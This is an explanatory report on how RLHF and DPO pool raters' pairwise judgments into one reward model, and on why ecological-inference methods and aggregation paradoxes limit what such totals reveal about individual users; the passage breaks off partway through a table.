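# Inferring Individual Values from Population-Level Feedback in AI Alignment

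## How many people's feedback becomes one model of preference

AI developers shape a language model's behaviour partly by asking many people to judge its answers, then training one model on the pooled judgments. These judgments are aggregate feedback if nobody records or uses information about who gave each one. Developers and researchers often treat the result as a description of "human preferences", which makes it easy to assume that it also describes what an individual user wants. This inference from a population to one of its members can fail even when the population's judgments are accurate and plentiful.

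The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters, people whom the developer pays or recruits to judge outputs, make pairwise comparisons by choosing the better of two responses. The developer fits a reward model, which gives each response a score, to those comparisons, and then trains the language model to write responses that score well. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised November 2026) describes RLHF as one component of post-training, the work that turns a raw text predictor into a usable assistant. Post-training now also includes training on worked examples and on tasks whose answers a computer can check. In academic tests, comparisons made by AI models perform about as well as human ones. Leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage, however, and the balance they strike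 between human and AI comparisons is not public. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports that the company engages crowd workers for "preference selection" and also trains the model towards a written constitution of values.

### One comparison, from the rater to the trained model

Data collection is among the most opaque parts of the process, so this section uses an older, well-documented case. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The company hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI, chose them partly by a screening test and by how often they agreed with its researchers, and gave them detailed written instructions. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier models. One of the paper's illustrative prompts is "List five ideas for how to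 regain enthusiasm for my career."

Suppose a contractor sees that prompt with two responses. Response A is a brisk list of practical steps. Response B is gentler and spends a paragraph on why people lose heart in their work. She picks A. (OpenAI in fact asked contractors to rank between four and nine responses at a time and split each ranking into pairs, so one sitting produced between 6 and 36 comparisons.)

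A rater's choice enters the dataset as three items: the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard dataset in this form, with no item identifying the rater. The developer may well know who the rater is, but the standard training procedure doesn't use this information. Developers usually discard the strength of the preference too. Lambert describes early work at Anthropic in which raters answered on an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, and the developers reduced each answer to a binary signal before training.

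The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, connects such picks to scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

When A and B have equal scores, the probability of picking A is one half, and it approaches one as A's lead grows. Fitting the reward model means adjusting the scores until the recorded picks are as probable as possible under the formula. If 100 contractors had compared A with B and 75 had picked A, the odds would be three to one, and the best-fitting gap between the scores would be the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. Only the gap enters the formula, so scores of 3.1 and 2.0 would fit as well as 103.1 and 102.0.

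In practice, to save money, OpenAI had only one contractor judge most of its comparisons, so the data for those pairs could not show a 75–25 split. The reward model, a language model modified to output a number instead of text, has to infer such a split from single judgments on many similar prompts. It then scores responses that nobody has rated.

In the last step, the developer trains the policy, which gives the probability of each response the language model could make to a prompt. Training rewards responses with high scores from the reward model and subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model, since a policy that moves far can exploit errors in the reward model. Under the best policy for this objective, each response's probability is its probability under the starting model multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the response's score and β is the weight of the penalty, then rescaled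 so that the probabilities sum to one.

If the starting model is equally likely to write A and B, a penalty weight of 1 gives a trained model that writes A three times as often as B, which happens to match the split among the contractors. With a weight of 0.2, the ratio becomes 3 to the fifth power, or 243 to one. Halpern and colleagues warn that a small gap in scores can move a large share of the probability in this way. Without anyone having decided that it should, the trained model almost never writes B, the response that a quarter of the contractors preferred.

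Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), uses no separate reward model and instead adjusts the policy directly to raise the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones. It keeps the Bradley–Terry formula but replaces the scores with the policy's log-probabilities relative to the starting model's.

### Where one reward function stands in for everyone

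The score r depends on the prompt and the response but has no term for the person, so the model assumes a shared reward function. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that the formula gives the same probability whoever supplies the label, and therefore assumes that all raters share one preference mechanism. DPO uses the same formula and so makes the same assumption.

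Taken literally, the formula implies that the 75 contractors who picked A and the 25 who picked B have the same underlying preference. Each of them, asked repeatedly, would pick A three times in four, and the 25 picked B by chance. But a group in which 75 people always prefer A and 25 always prefer B would produce the same dataset and the same score gap of 1.1. Such lasting differences between people's preferences are called heterogeneity.

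Sometimes the literal reading is about right. Liu and colleagues give the example of a user asking a model whether it knows who the South African president is. The rater preferred the response naming Cyril Ramaphosa to the one naming Jacob Zuma. A rater who picked Zuma, the outdated answer, would have made a mistake, and pooling many raters' choices is a good way to correct mistakes. Lambert, by contrast, prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better, a question that no fact can settle. The career prompt falls somewhere between these examples, probably closer to the poems.

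Halpern and colleagues grant that pooling feedback has worked well on tasks where raters largely agree. They worry about tasks where raters disagree more, because fitting one score per response in effect settles the disagreement by a rule that nobody openly chose. In an idealised setting, that rule is the Borda count, which scores each response by the average rate at which it beats the others.

One common refinement gives each rater a reliability number that multiplies the score gap in the formula, so a careful rater's picks follow the scores closely and a careless rater's picks are nearly random. This helps with inattention but does much less for disagreement. As long as the reliability numbers are positive, all raters in the model share the same ranking of responses and differ only in how faithfully they report it. Someone who sincerely and consistently prefers lower-scored responses would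 therefore be classed as a poor rater.

### Whose preference the developer wants to know

When people don't share a reward function, "what people prefer" can mean several different quantities. Liu and colleagues regard choosing among them as the central statistical challenge, ahead of fitting a richer model. A developer might want to estimate how well a response serves the population on average, what a subgroup prefers (such as people who have recently lost a job), or what the person who typed the prompt prefers.

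Within one set of picks, the whole group, a subgroup and an individual can have different preferences. Suppose that 20 of the 100 contractors had recently lost a job, and that 15 of those 20 picked B. The whole group favours A by 75 to 25, the subgroup favours B by 15 to 5, and a given member of the subgroup may have picked A. Someone who has only the pooled total knows the 75 to 25 split, but not the subgroup's split or that member's pick.

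*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and it concedes that the average contractor's preference may be the wrong target where people disagree. For text that disproportionately affects a minority group, it suggests giving more weight to raters from that group. This requires knowing which raters belong to the group, which the three-item dataset doesn't record.

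The figures may also describe a different population from the one the deployed system serves. Raters judge outputs for training or testing, and most users may never have rated anything for the system they use. OpenAI's contractors were mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. The customers who wrote the prompts came mostly from a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees, and some were building products for their own users. The contractors saw each prompt without the setting in which someone would read the answer. They had to guess what the writer meant, and the researchers acknowledged that the contractors might guess wrong.

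Halpern and colleagues list the inference from raters to users separately from the inferences to new prompts and new responses. It requires that the raters resemble the users in the preferences that matter, and that a person doing paid work under instructions judges responses roughly as a person with a real need would. Lambert lists the second condition among the field's open questions, noting that it is unclear whether preferences from a professional setting transfer to users, and whether crowd workers follow their instructions or their own values.

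More data of the same kind does not help with either condition. A million more comparisons from the same 40 contractors would give a very precise estimate of only those 40 people's preferences. OpenAI did test how well its model generalised to other people's preferences by hiring a second set of contractors, who had produced none of the training data and taken no screening test. But they came from the same vendors and did the same paid task, so the test showed how well the model generalised from some raters to others. Companies can also collect judgments directly from users, through thumbs-up buttons or side-by-side answers in the product. This narrows the gap between raters and users but creates other problems.

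### Choices, preferences and values

So far "pick" and "preference" have stood in for each other, and the literature often runs them together with "values" as well. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, pull them apart. A choice is an act: the contractor clicks on A. A preference is an ordering of two options, and the authors call it a thin concept because it holds nothing beyond the bare notion that one option is better. Even then the word covers several things, including a disposition to choose one option, a liking for it, and a considered judgment in its favour. Values are the richer concepts from which people build their preferences, such as helpfulness, honesty, beauty or health. (Reinforcement learning has an unrelated technical use of "value", for a numerical estimate of future reward.)

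On this account, a person evaluates the options under several concepts, weighs the evaluations against one another where possible, and then decides. The contractor might find A more practical and B kinder, give practicality more weight in this case, and click on A. Her neighbour might click on A because it is shorter. Their entries in the dataset are identical, but they could disagree on the next prompt if the practical answer is the longer one. The reasons therefore matter even to a developer who cares only about prediction, because without them it is hard to say how a person's preference extends to cases the person has not judged.

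The data record people's choices but not their values. A developer infers preferences from those choices by making an assumption about noise, but some choices may have no preference behind them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people can face options so different in kind that they neither prefer one nor rate the two as equal. A rating scale with an even number of points doesn't allow a tie, so a rater in that position still has to pick one, and the choice looks like any other comparison in the dataset.

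OpenAI asked the contractors who rated its models' answers to infer what the writer of the prompt intended and to attend to truthfulness and potential harm. This differs from asking which answer they would like to receive. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call ratings of this sort "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments and hold that they are typically not the raters' preferences as end users. They argue that RLHF, as developers use it, aligns a system with a standard for good assistance, regardless of what its users privately want. The argument has considerable merit. If it is right, the pooled feedback is better evidence of a shared standard than of anyone's wishes, and some of the disagreement in it is about how to apply that standard. Still, the instructions cannot have eliminated the raters' own influence on the data. OpenAI's researchers thought that their contractors' beliefs, cultural backgrounds and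 personal histories might well affect judgments that involved values.

Even a perfect record of one person's choices would not fully reveal that person's values. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes several things an AI system might follow: a person's instructions, intentions, preferences as revealed by behaviour, preferences if they were rational and well informed, interests, and moral values. Observed choices are a weak guide to the later items. People choose things that harm them, out of ignorance or addiction, and people who have had few opportunities may learn to want little. Answers also depend on how a question is worded. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories. Most say yes, but the same people might answer differently if asked whether, all things considered,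 such a model ought to exist.

Someone who has never rated a response might type the career prompt tomorrow. The developer's reward model scores brisk lists higher because raters chose them in about three in four of the relevant comparisons. Those raters were paid and working under instructions, and nobody recorded their reasons. What can the developer conclude about this person from the raters' pooled choices?

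## What group totals reveal about the individuals in them

If the person who typed the career prompt is a random draw from the same population as the contractors, the developer can conclude from the pooled choices only that there is roughly a 75% chance this person prefers the brisk list. That figure describes the developer's uncertainty, and it may no longer be right once the developer learns more about the person. If the person has recently lost a job, for example, the developer needs the rate among people in that position, which the total of 75 to 25 doesn't provide.

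Political scientists faced the same problem about a century ago. Officials publish election results for each precinct, a small area that shares a polling place, but ballots are secret, so there is no record of how each group of residents voted. Estimating facts about individuals or subgroups from group totals is called ecological inference. King (1997), in *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*, traces the name to ecology, the science of living things and their environments. The researcher uses a precinct's total, which describes a voter's environment, to learn about the voter.

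### When a pattern among groups reverses among individuals

The best-known demonstration that inferring individual traits from group totals can go wrong is the sociologist W. S. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950). It used the 1930 United States census, which counted about 97 million people aged ten and over. About 10% of those born abroad could not read and write (1.3 million of 13.2 million), compared with about 3% of those born in the country (2.6 million of 84.1 million). Across individuals, foreign birth and illiteracy therefore had a positive correlation of 0.118, on a scale from −1 to 1.

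Robinson then compared places instead of people. The percentage born abroad and the percentage illiterate had a correlation of −0.526 across the states and −0.619 across the census's nine large regions. Researchers who rechecked the state data in 2011 got −0.46, which is still clearly negative. States with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy, even though immigrants were about three times as likely to be illiterate, because immigrants tended to settle in states where the native-born population was more literate. Anyone who applied the state figures to individuals would have wrongly concluded that immigrants were more literate than natives. The ecological fallacy is the mistake of assuming that a pattern among groups also holds among the individuals in them. It is related to Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison that holds within every group reverses in the combined total.

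Robinson's explanation uses a table with four cells for each place: foreign-born and illiterate, foreign-born and literate, native and illiterate, native and literate. The individual correlation depends on the numbers in the four cells, but the correlation between places depends only on the row and column totals, which many different sets of cell numbers can produce. Even when the two correlations have the same sign, their sizes can differ greatly. Robinson found that the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203 for individuals, 0.773 for states and 0.946 for regions.

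The pattern among groups can also change direction from one place to another. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026) examines the 1968 presidential election, in which George Wallace ran as a third-party candidate on a segregationist platform. In South Carolina, counties with larger Black populations gave Wallace fewer votes, as one would expect if Black voters did not support him. In neighbouring North Carolina, counties with larger Black populations gave him more. But in an academic survey of that election, only 0.3% of Black respondents who said they had voted in the former Confederate states reported voting for him. The difference between North Carolina's counties came from White voters, who supported Wallace more strongly in areas where more Black people lived. Someone who looked only at the North Carolina county totals could wrongly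 conclude that Black voters favoured Wallace more than other voters did.

### What a total guarantees

Some conclusions do follow from totals with no assumption about how anyone behaves. Let p be a subgroup's share of the population, s the rate at which its members approve of a response, r the rate at which everyone else approves, and t the overall rate. Among N people, pN belong to the subgroup, and s × pN of them approve. The others contribute r × (1 − p)N approvals. Adding the two and dividing by N gives

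t = p·s + (1 − p)·r

By the accounting identity, the overall rate is the sum of the subgroup rates, each weighted by that subgroup's share of the population. The identity is exact, but with two subgroups it is one equation with two unknowns. In the earlier example, 20 of the 100 contractors had lost a job, and the true split was 0.75 = 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.875. The total would be the same if all 20 had picked A along with 55 of the other 80, or if none of the 20 had picked A and 75 of the other 80 had.

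The unknowns do have limits, because a rate cannot fall below 0 or rise above 1. Setting r to 1 in the identity gives the lowest value that s can take, and setting r to 0 gives the highest:

max(0, (t − (1 − p)) / p) ≤ s ≤ min(1, t / p)

Duncan and Davis published a method in 1953 for using group totals to bound a subgroup's rate. Suppose that 30 of 100 raters belong to a subgroup, and that 90 of the 100 approve of a response. Even if all ten who disapprove belong to the subgroup, its other 20 members approve, so its approval rate is at least two thirds. If only 60 raters approve, the whole subgroup could be among them or among the 40 who disapprove, so its approval rate could be anything from 0 to 100%.

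A total therefore restricts a subgroup's rate only when the people on one side of the question are too few to make up the whole subgroup. For a subgroup with 5% of the population, the bounds exclude some rates only if the overall rate is above 95% or below 5%. In a pool of 100, a single person is a subgroup with a 1% share, and the total determines that person's answer only if all 100 people answer the same way.

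Keeping separate totals for each place or product can greatly narrow the bounds on a subgroup's approval rate. In a hypothetical case, two products have 1,000 different raters each. The subgroup makes up 900 of the first product's raters and 100 of the second's, and the products receive 400 and 750 approvals respectively. At most 100 of the first product's approvals came from outside the subgroup, so between 300 and 400 came from within it. For the second product, between 0 and 100 members of the subgroup approved. Across both products, between 300 and 500 of the subgroup's 1,000 members approved, or 30% to 50%. If the developer had kept only the combined total of 1,150 approvals from 2,000 people, the range would have been 15% to 100%.

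The same reasoning covers people who hold two preferences at once. If 60% of users want brief answers and 60% want formal ones, at least 20% must want both, because the two groups add up to 120%. At most 60% want both, which happens when the two groups are the same people. In general, if shares a and b of a population have two traits, the share with both lies between max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b). Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, a survey of methods for drawing conclusions from incomplete data, credits Hoeffding and Fréchet with bounds for this kind of problem. Later in this report, the same arithmetic limits what an experiment can show about how many users a product change harmed.

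A description of a typical user that lists what most people want may therefore fit nobody. If 60% of users want a third trait, the lower bound falls to zero, so it is possible that no one wants all three. Ten traits with 90% support each could also describe nobody, since a different tenth of the population might reject each one. A developer who assumed that the preferences for brevity and formality were unrelated would estimate that 36% of users want both. That is a reasonable first guess, but it depends on that assumption, and the two totals are equally consistent with 25% or 55%.

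Econometricians call a quantity confined to a range in this way partially identified. Collecting more totals of the same kind makes the estimates of the range's ends more precise but does not narrow the range. Molinari describes the practice of reporting the range that the data alone allow, then adding assumptions and showing how much each one narrows it.

### Fitting a line through many groups

Researchers who want a single number usually get it by comparing places. The oldest method, from a 1953 paper by Leo Goodman, plots each precinct as a point, with the subgroup's share p on the horizontal axis and the overall rate t on the vertical axis, and fits a straight line. The method uses a line because the accounting identity can be rearranged as t = r + (s − r)p. If s and r were the same in every precinct, the points would fall on a line whose height is r where the subgroup is absent and s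 where it makes up the whole precinct. Few precincts are close to either extreme, so researchers extend the line to both extremes to estimate r and s.

Freedman, Klein and colleagues (1990), in *Ecological Regression and Voting Rights*, examined the use of ecological regression in a lawsuit over electoral districts in Los Angeles County. They consulted for the county, which was the defendant. For the 1982 sheriff's primary, the regression line predicted that the main Hispanic candidate would get votes from 7.4% of registered voters in a precinct with no Hispanic registrants and 18.4% in one with only Hispanic registrants. The plaintiffs' experts took these as the rates at which non-Hispanic and Hispanic registrants had turned out and voted for him. That requires Hispanic registrants to have behaved alike, apart from random variation, whether they were rich or poor and lived in the suburbs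 or the barrio. Freedman and his co-authors called this the constancy assumption and showed that it did not fit the county. They also reported that the method estimated one State Assembly candidate's support among Hispanic voters at 231%.

To show how much depends on the assumption, they proposed the neighbourhood model, which assumes instead that people in the same precinct vote alike whatever their ethnic group, so any difference between the groups comes from where they live. In a precinct with 50 Hispanic registrants, 450 others and 40 votes for the candidate, the neighbourhood model assigns 4 of the votes to Hispanic registrants, while Goodman's regression assigns them about 9. The researchers could check both methods on party registration because they knew that 66.8% of Hispanic registrants and 53.5% of the others were Democrats, a difference of 13 points. Regression overestimated the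 difference at 30 points. The neighbourhood model came closer but underestimated it at 6.5 points.

King's 1997 model keeps every estimate within the bounds, which rules out impossible answers such as 231%. In each precinct, the accounting identity allows only certain pairs of rates, one for the subgroup and one for everyone else, and these pairs form a line inside a square on a graph. King assumes that the true pairs for all precincts come from a single bell-shaped distribution, cut off at the edges of the square. The method fits this distribution to all the lines together, then uses it to estimate which part of each precinct's line is most plausible. King likens this to tomography, which reconstructs the inside of a body from X-rays taken at many angles. He reports accurate results in several datasets with known answers, but acknowledges that no method can be accurate in every instance,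 because the individual information is missing.

King's basic model adds structure but keeps the central assumption of Goodman's regression. Kuriwaki and McCartan show that it identifies the subgroup rates under the same condition, because it draws every precinct's rates from the same distribution, whatever the precinct's composition. King's model often makes better use of limited data when that condition holds, but both methods are biased when it fails.

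### The condition behind a single estimate

The general form of the condition is called coarsening at random, since adding people up into totals makes the data coarser. Write B for the subgroup rates in a place (s and r above), X for the place's composition, N for the number of people in it, and Z for other things known about it, its covariates. With E for an expected value, the condition is

E[B | Z, X, N] = E[B | Z]

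Under this assumption, among places with the same covariates Z, the expected subgroup rates do not depend on how large the subgroup is or how many people live there. The rates may differ from place to place, as long as the differences are not systematically related to composition or size. This is weaker than requiring identical rates everywhere, but it is still a strong assumption, especially when Z is empty, as in the basic versions of Goodman's and King's methods. The neighbourhood model replaces it with a different strong assumption.

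The condition usually fails because people don't end up in places at random. They move to be near work, relatives or people like themselves, and the places influence them in turn. McCartan and Kuriwaki (2026), in *Identification and Semiparametric Estimation of Conditional Means from Aggregate Data*, point out that without covariates the condition would imply that White voters in Seattle have the same preferences as White voters in a heavily Republican rural area of Georgia. In the Wallace example, it would imply that White voters in North Carolina's mostly White mountain counties supported him at the same rate as White voters in the lowland counties with large Black populations.

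Covariates can correct the error if they capture what connects a precinct's composition with its residents' behaviour. The researcher fits a regression in which each subgroup's rate can vary with, say, a precinct's income and distance from a city. The fitted model then predicts what the rate would be in each precinct if everyone there belonged to the subgroup, with income and distance unchanged. The subgroup's estimated rate is the average of these predictions, weighted by how many of its members live in each precinct.

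Places must still differ in composition after the researcher controls for covariates, or there is nothing to compare. Kuriwaki and McCartan suggest controlling the Wallace data for the share of each county's population that was enslaved in 1860. The assumption that White support for Wallace was unrelated to the number of Black voters is more believable among counties with similar histories. But that share predicts a county's later Black population so well that little variation remains, and the estimate becomes highly unstable. Estimates of differences between men and women have this problem even without controls, because nearly every place is about half women.

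Researchers cannot confirm from totals alone that the condition holds. McCartan and Kuriwaki offer a statistical test but warn that it has limited power, and they recommend a sensitivity analysis instead. This analysis estimates how strongly an unmeasured feature of places would have to be related to both composition and outcome to overturn the result. The researcher then has to judge whether such a feature is likely to exist.

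### Checking the estimates against the truth

Researchers can rarely check an ecological estimate, since they make one only when they lack the individual data. Kuriwaki and McCartan found two cases in which the individual data exist. One is North Carolina, where the public voter file lists each registered voter's race, party and precinct. Kuriwaki and McCartan combined 5.1 million records into totals for 2,465 precincts, applied several methods to the totals, and compared the results with the file. The table gives the percentage of each group registered as Democrats.

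| | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter file (truth) | 19.5 | 73.8 | 33.2 |
| Goodman's regression | 17.5 | 84.8 | 8.1 |
| King's 1997 model | 13.8 | 85.8 | 85.9 |
| Regression with covariates | 17.6 | 84.2 | 28.7 |

Every method overestimated racial polarisation. The true gap between Black and White voters was 54 points, but King's model estimated it at 72. Adding covariates (education, income, age, population density and distance from a city or university) reduced that to about 67. Black voters in heavily Black precincts were more Democratic than Black voters elsewhere, and those precincts have the most influence on the estimate for Black voters. For Hispanic voters, Goodman's and King's methods gave opposite answers, both badly wrong. No precinct was more than 27% Hispanic, so both methods had to extrapolate far beyond the data. King's estimate for Hispanic voters was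 53 points too high. Its standard error, the usual measure of statistical uncertainty, was about one point, so a developer who looked only at that figure would have thought the estimate excellent.

Still, the methods got the direction of the Black–White difference right. Kuriwaki and McCartan find it hard to think of a missing covariate strong enough to erase the gap, and they remain confident that registration is racially polarised. They are less confident in the Wallace example, where omitting just one covariate, the county's state, could bias the estimate by nearly 1 on a scale from −1 to 1.

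The other test concerned ticket-splitting, voting for one party's presidential candidate and another party's candidate for the House of Representatives. Anonymous ballot records from 63 congressional districts in 2020 showed that 5.2% of people who voted for a major-party presidential candidate backed the opposite party for the House. The methods tended to underestimate this figure. In part of one Wisconsin district, 16% of Joe Biden's voters chose the Republican incumbent for the House, but the regression line gave 9%. It also implied that 102% of Donald Trump's voters chose the incumbent. Across the districts, regression without covariates was off by an average of 3.4 percentage points even with impossible values ruled out, a large error for such a small quantity. Adding covariates helped only modestly.

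The cause resembles the one in North Carolina. Both Biden and Trump voters were least likely to split their tickets in precincts where nearly everyone voted for their candidate. In both tests, people surrounded by their own group behaved more like the stereotype of that group, and estimates that relied on such places exaggerated how much the groups differed. Sorting can also push the error the other way, as it did in North Carolina in 1968, where the error was large enough to reverse the sign.

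### Assuming a direction instead of a size

A researcher who doubts the condition but finds the bounds too wide has a middle course. Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2025), in *Monotone Ecological Inference*, replace exact assumptions with assumptions about direction. They separate two associations that group totals mix together. One, δ_B, reflects how the outcome differs between the groups within the same place. The other, δ_W, reflects how the outcome changes, among people of the same group, as the subgroup's share of the place rises. If D is the true difference between the subgroup's rate and everyone else's, the errors of the two older methods are

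Goodman's estimate − D = δ_W / V₁

neighbourhood estimate − D = −δ_B / V₂

where V₁ is the variance of the subgroup's share across places and V₂ is the variance of membership across individuals. Both are positive. Goodman's regression is therefore right only if δ_W is zero, and the neighbourhood model only if δ_B is zero. But if the two associations have the same sign, one method overshoots and the other undershoots, and the truth lies between them. Elzayn and his co-authors call this shared sign contextual reinforcement: the place amplifies whatever difference already exists between the groups.

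They applied the idea to Covid-19 vaccination in 3,115 American counties, using each county's vaccination rate and its Republican share of the 2020 presidential vote. With no assumptions, the vaccination rate among Republicans could have been anywhere from 77.4 percentage points below that of other voters to 52.8 points above it. Goodman's regression put it 47.9 points below, and the neighbourhood model put it 5.5 points below. Under contextual reinforcement, the true gap lies between these two estimates. That range is still wide, but Republicans have the lower vaccination rate throughout it.

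The case for the assumption was partly theoretical, since Republican counties were likely to elect officials who opposed vaccine mandates and to have social norms that discouraged vaccination. Elzayn and colleagues also matched individual health records with voter registrations for about 1.3 million people, and both associations were negative in that sample. The sample wasn't representative enough to measure the national gap by itself, but it could support a claim about the direction of the associations.

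A wrong assumption about direction still leads to serious errors. In North Carolina in 1968, Black voters supported Wallace less than White voters in the same county did, while White voters supported him more where the Black population was larger. The two associations had opposite signs. A researcher who assumed they reinforced each other would have confidently concluded that Black voters supported Wallace more than other voters did.

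### Countries, languages and products as precincts

To use these methods on feedback about an AI system, a developer needs groups equivalent to precincts, each with a total and a description of who is in it. Countries, languages and products are the natural candidates. For example, a developer might know what share of answers users in each country approve of and, from a survey, what share of those users are over 60, but not which approvals came from older users. The standard three-item dataset lacks this information. Unless someone adds a country or product to the records, there is only one total, and only the bounds apply.

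To see how the fallacy could arise, suppose users in two countries judge the same formal answers. Older users make up 10% of users in the first country and 50% in the second. In both countries, 40% of older users approve of the answers, while younger users approve at a rate of 50% in the first country and 90% in the second. The developer sees overall approval of 49% and 65%. A line through these totals, plotted against the share of older users, gives 85% approval for older users and 45% for younger ones. The developer would conclude that older users are almost twice as likely to approve of formal answers, although in each country they are less likely to approve than younger users. The developer could not detect the mistake from the totals, because 85% lies within the Duncan–Davis bounds for both countries.

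Coarsening at random is hard to believe when the units are countries, languages or products. Customs, education and the ages of AI users vary between countries, and some of these probably affect preferences. Language raises similar doubts. People choose products such as coding tools or companion apps for what they want from them, so users of different products are likely to have different preferences. Adjusting for covariates might help across a hundred countries, but with only a handful of products, there is almost nothing left to compare once the developer has accounted for how the products differ.

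AI feedback also has complications that elections mostly lack. Voters in neighbouring precincts usually choose between the same candidates, whereas users in different countries type different prompts and judge different responses. A lower approval rate may mean that the users are harder to please or that the model writes worse answers in their language. The demographic data for each unit must also match the people who gave feedback, because older people may be 20% of a country's users but 5% of those who ever press a thumbs-up button. Kuriwaki and McCartan have a similar problem with the Wallace data. They measure Wallace's votes as a share of all voting-age adults, so differences in turnout between Black and White residents also affect the pattern.

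The condition would be plausible if chance decided who went into which unit. Imagine a vendor that protects raters' privacy by shuffling them into batches of ten and reporting only each batch's approval rate and share of older raters. The share of older raters in a batch would then have no systematic connection with tastes within each age group, and Goodman's line would recover the subgroup rates given enough batches. The batches would have to be small, so that their shares of older raters differed enough to fit the line. If 30% of all raters are older, the share typically varies by about 14 percentage points between batches of ten, but by only about 1.4 points between batches of 1,000.

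The secret ballot forces election researchers to work from totals, but developers face no such constraint. The company or its vendor often knows who gave each judgment and could ask raters the relevant questions. Matching the answers to the judgments, even for a sample, would fill in the inner cells of Robinson's table with counts, so developers would not have to rely on a doubtful assumption. The counts would still describe only a subgroup, and the contractors who had lost a job disagreed among themselves, so a new user who has lost a job could resemble either side.

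## How adding up preferences can contradict the people counted

Even if a developer records who gave each judgment and knows exactly what every rater prefers, adding up those preferences can produce a result that contradicts the raters. Some of these results give the developer false beliefs about individuals, while others only make it hard to choose one behaviour for everybody. Statisticians, voting theorists and economists found most of them long before language models existed and call them paradoxes, though the mechanisms are simple.

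### A model that leads overall and trails in every group

A company offers two models and asks 1,000 users of each whether they are satisfied.

| | Novices satisfied | Experts satisfied | All users satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 of 100 (90%) | 360 of 900 (40%) | 450 of 1,000 (45%) |
| Model B | 765 of 900 (85%) | 30 of 100 (30%) | 795 of 1,000 (79.5%) |

Novices and experts are both satisfied more often with model A than with model B, yet B leads overall by 79.5% to 45%. Experts are harder to please, and they make up 90% of A's users but only 10% of B's. Each overall figure is an average of the two groups' rates, weighted by their shares of that model's users. People often overlook those weights, which *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021) identifies as the likely crux of Simpson's paradox. A developer who saw only the overall figures would move everyone to B, even though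 both groups were satisfied more often with A.

The paradox disappears when novices make up the same share of both models' users. If that share is w, A satisfies 40 + 50w per cent and B satisfies 30 + 55w per cent, so A leads by between 5 and 10 points whatever w is. Assigning users to models at random makes the shares roughly equal. A pairwise comparison makes them equal for the two responses compared, because everyone who votes has seen both. If most novices and most experts prefer A to B, then so do most people. The paradox can return when novices compare A with a third response, experts compare B with it, and the developer uses the results to rank A against B.

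Splitting the data isn't always right, however. Suppose the company sorts conversations by length instead of by expertise. A model that solves problems faster shortens conversations, which moves some of them from the long group to the short one. Comparing models within each group would miss part of this benefit, so the overall figure is the better guide.

The conditions for reversals exist in real feedback. Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, is a public site where users compare answers from two models and vote. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) reports that Arena's data lean heavily towards certain topics and that model rankings change with the type of prompt. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, analysed about 89,000 Arena votes on 52 models. Grok-4 ranked in the top five overall but last among votes in Afro-Asiatic languages, the family that includes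 Arabic. By their count, opposing votes on the same pair of models cancelled about 72% of all decisive votes.

The 72% cancellation is less striking than it sounds, because any pair of models whose votes split 64 to 36 has that much, and Arena tends to pair models of similar strength. Separate rankings for each language fitted the votes much more closely than the global ranking did, which is better evidence of real disagreement, though some of that improvement may come from fitting many scores to small groups of votes. Moondra and colleagues liken their result to Simpson's paradox, but they found rankings that differ between groups, whereas in Simpson's paradox a model would win in every group and lose overall.

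A total can also hide an effect without reversing it, which is a milder form of the paradox. *Intra-Fairness Dynamics* (2026) tested whether training a model to be less biased about one attribute made it more biased about others. It found no such harm across all contexts combined, but in ambiguous contexts the model had become significantly worse on physical appearance, sexual orientation and disability.

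### The typical user who doesn't exist

Three equally large groups of users say whether they want an assistant to be brief, to be formal and to explain its reasoning. The first group wants only brevity and formality, the second only brevity and explanations, and the third only formality and explanations. Two thirds of users want each trait, so a developer who follows the majority on each one builds an assistant with all three, which no group wants.

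Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker studied this pattern in elections. Someone who votes 110 adds to the count for 111 in two of the three places without having chosen 111. In their scoring, a vote for the exact combination gives it three times as much support as a vote that matches it in two places.

They also checked 1.8 million ballots cast in Los Angeles County in 1990, when voters faced 28 propositions. Nobody had voted for the combination that won, which is hardly surprising given 268 million possible combinations of yes and no. The result for three related propositions, all environmental bonds, is more telling. Separate majorities backed the first, rejected the second and backed the third, but fewer than 6% of voters had chosen that combination, while 26% had voted yes to all three and 25% no to all three.

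The composite describes users badly, but it can still be a reasonable way for an assistant to behave. In the example, 111 matches every user's preferences on two of the three traits, whereas 110 would match one group on all three and the other two groups on only one each. This defence assumes that users value each trait separately. Someone who would welcome either a brief answer or a full explanation, but finds a brief explanation useless, may like the composite least.

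If average support for three traits exceeds two thirds, at least one person must want all three, so the composite matches somebody. This follows from the same arithmetic that bounds how many people hold two preferences at once. A developer who has kept each person's answers together can instead count how many people want each combination.

### Most people outvoted on most questions

Now suppose that five users state their preferences on three default settings.

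| | Ask clarifying questions | Add warnings | Use humour | Matches if all three are on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User 1 | yes | no | no | 1 of 3 |
| User 2 | no | yes | no | 1 of 3 |
| User 3 | no | no | yes | 1 of 3 |
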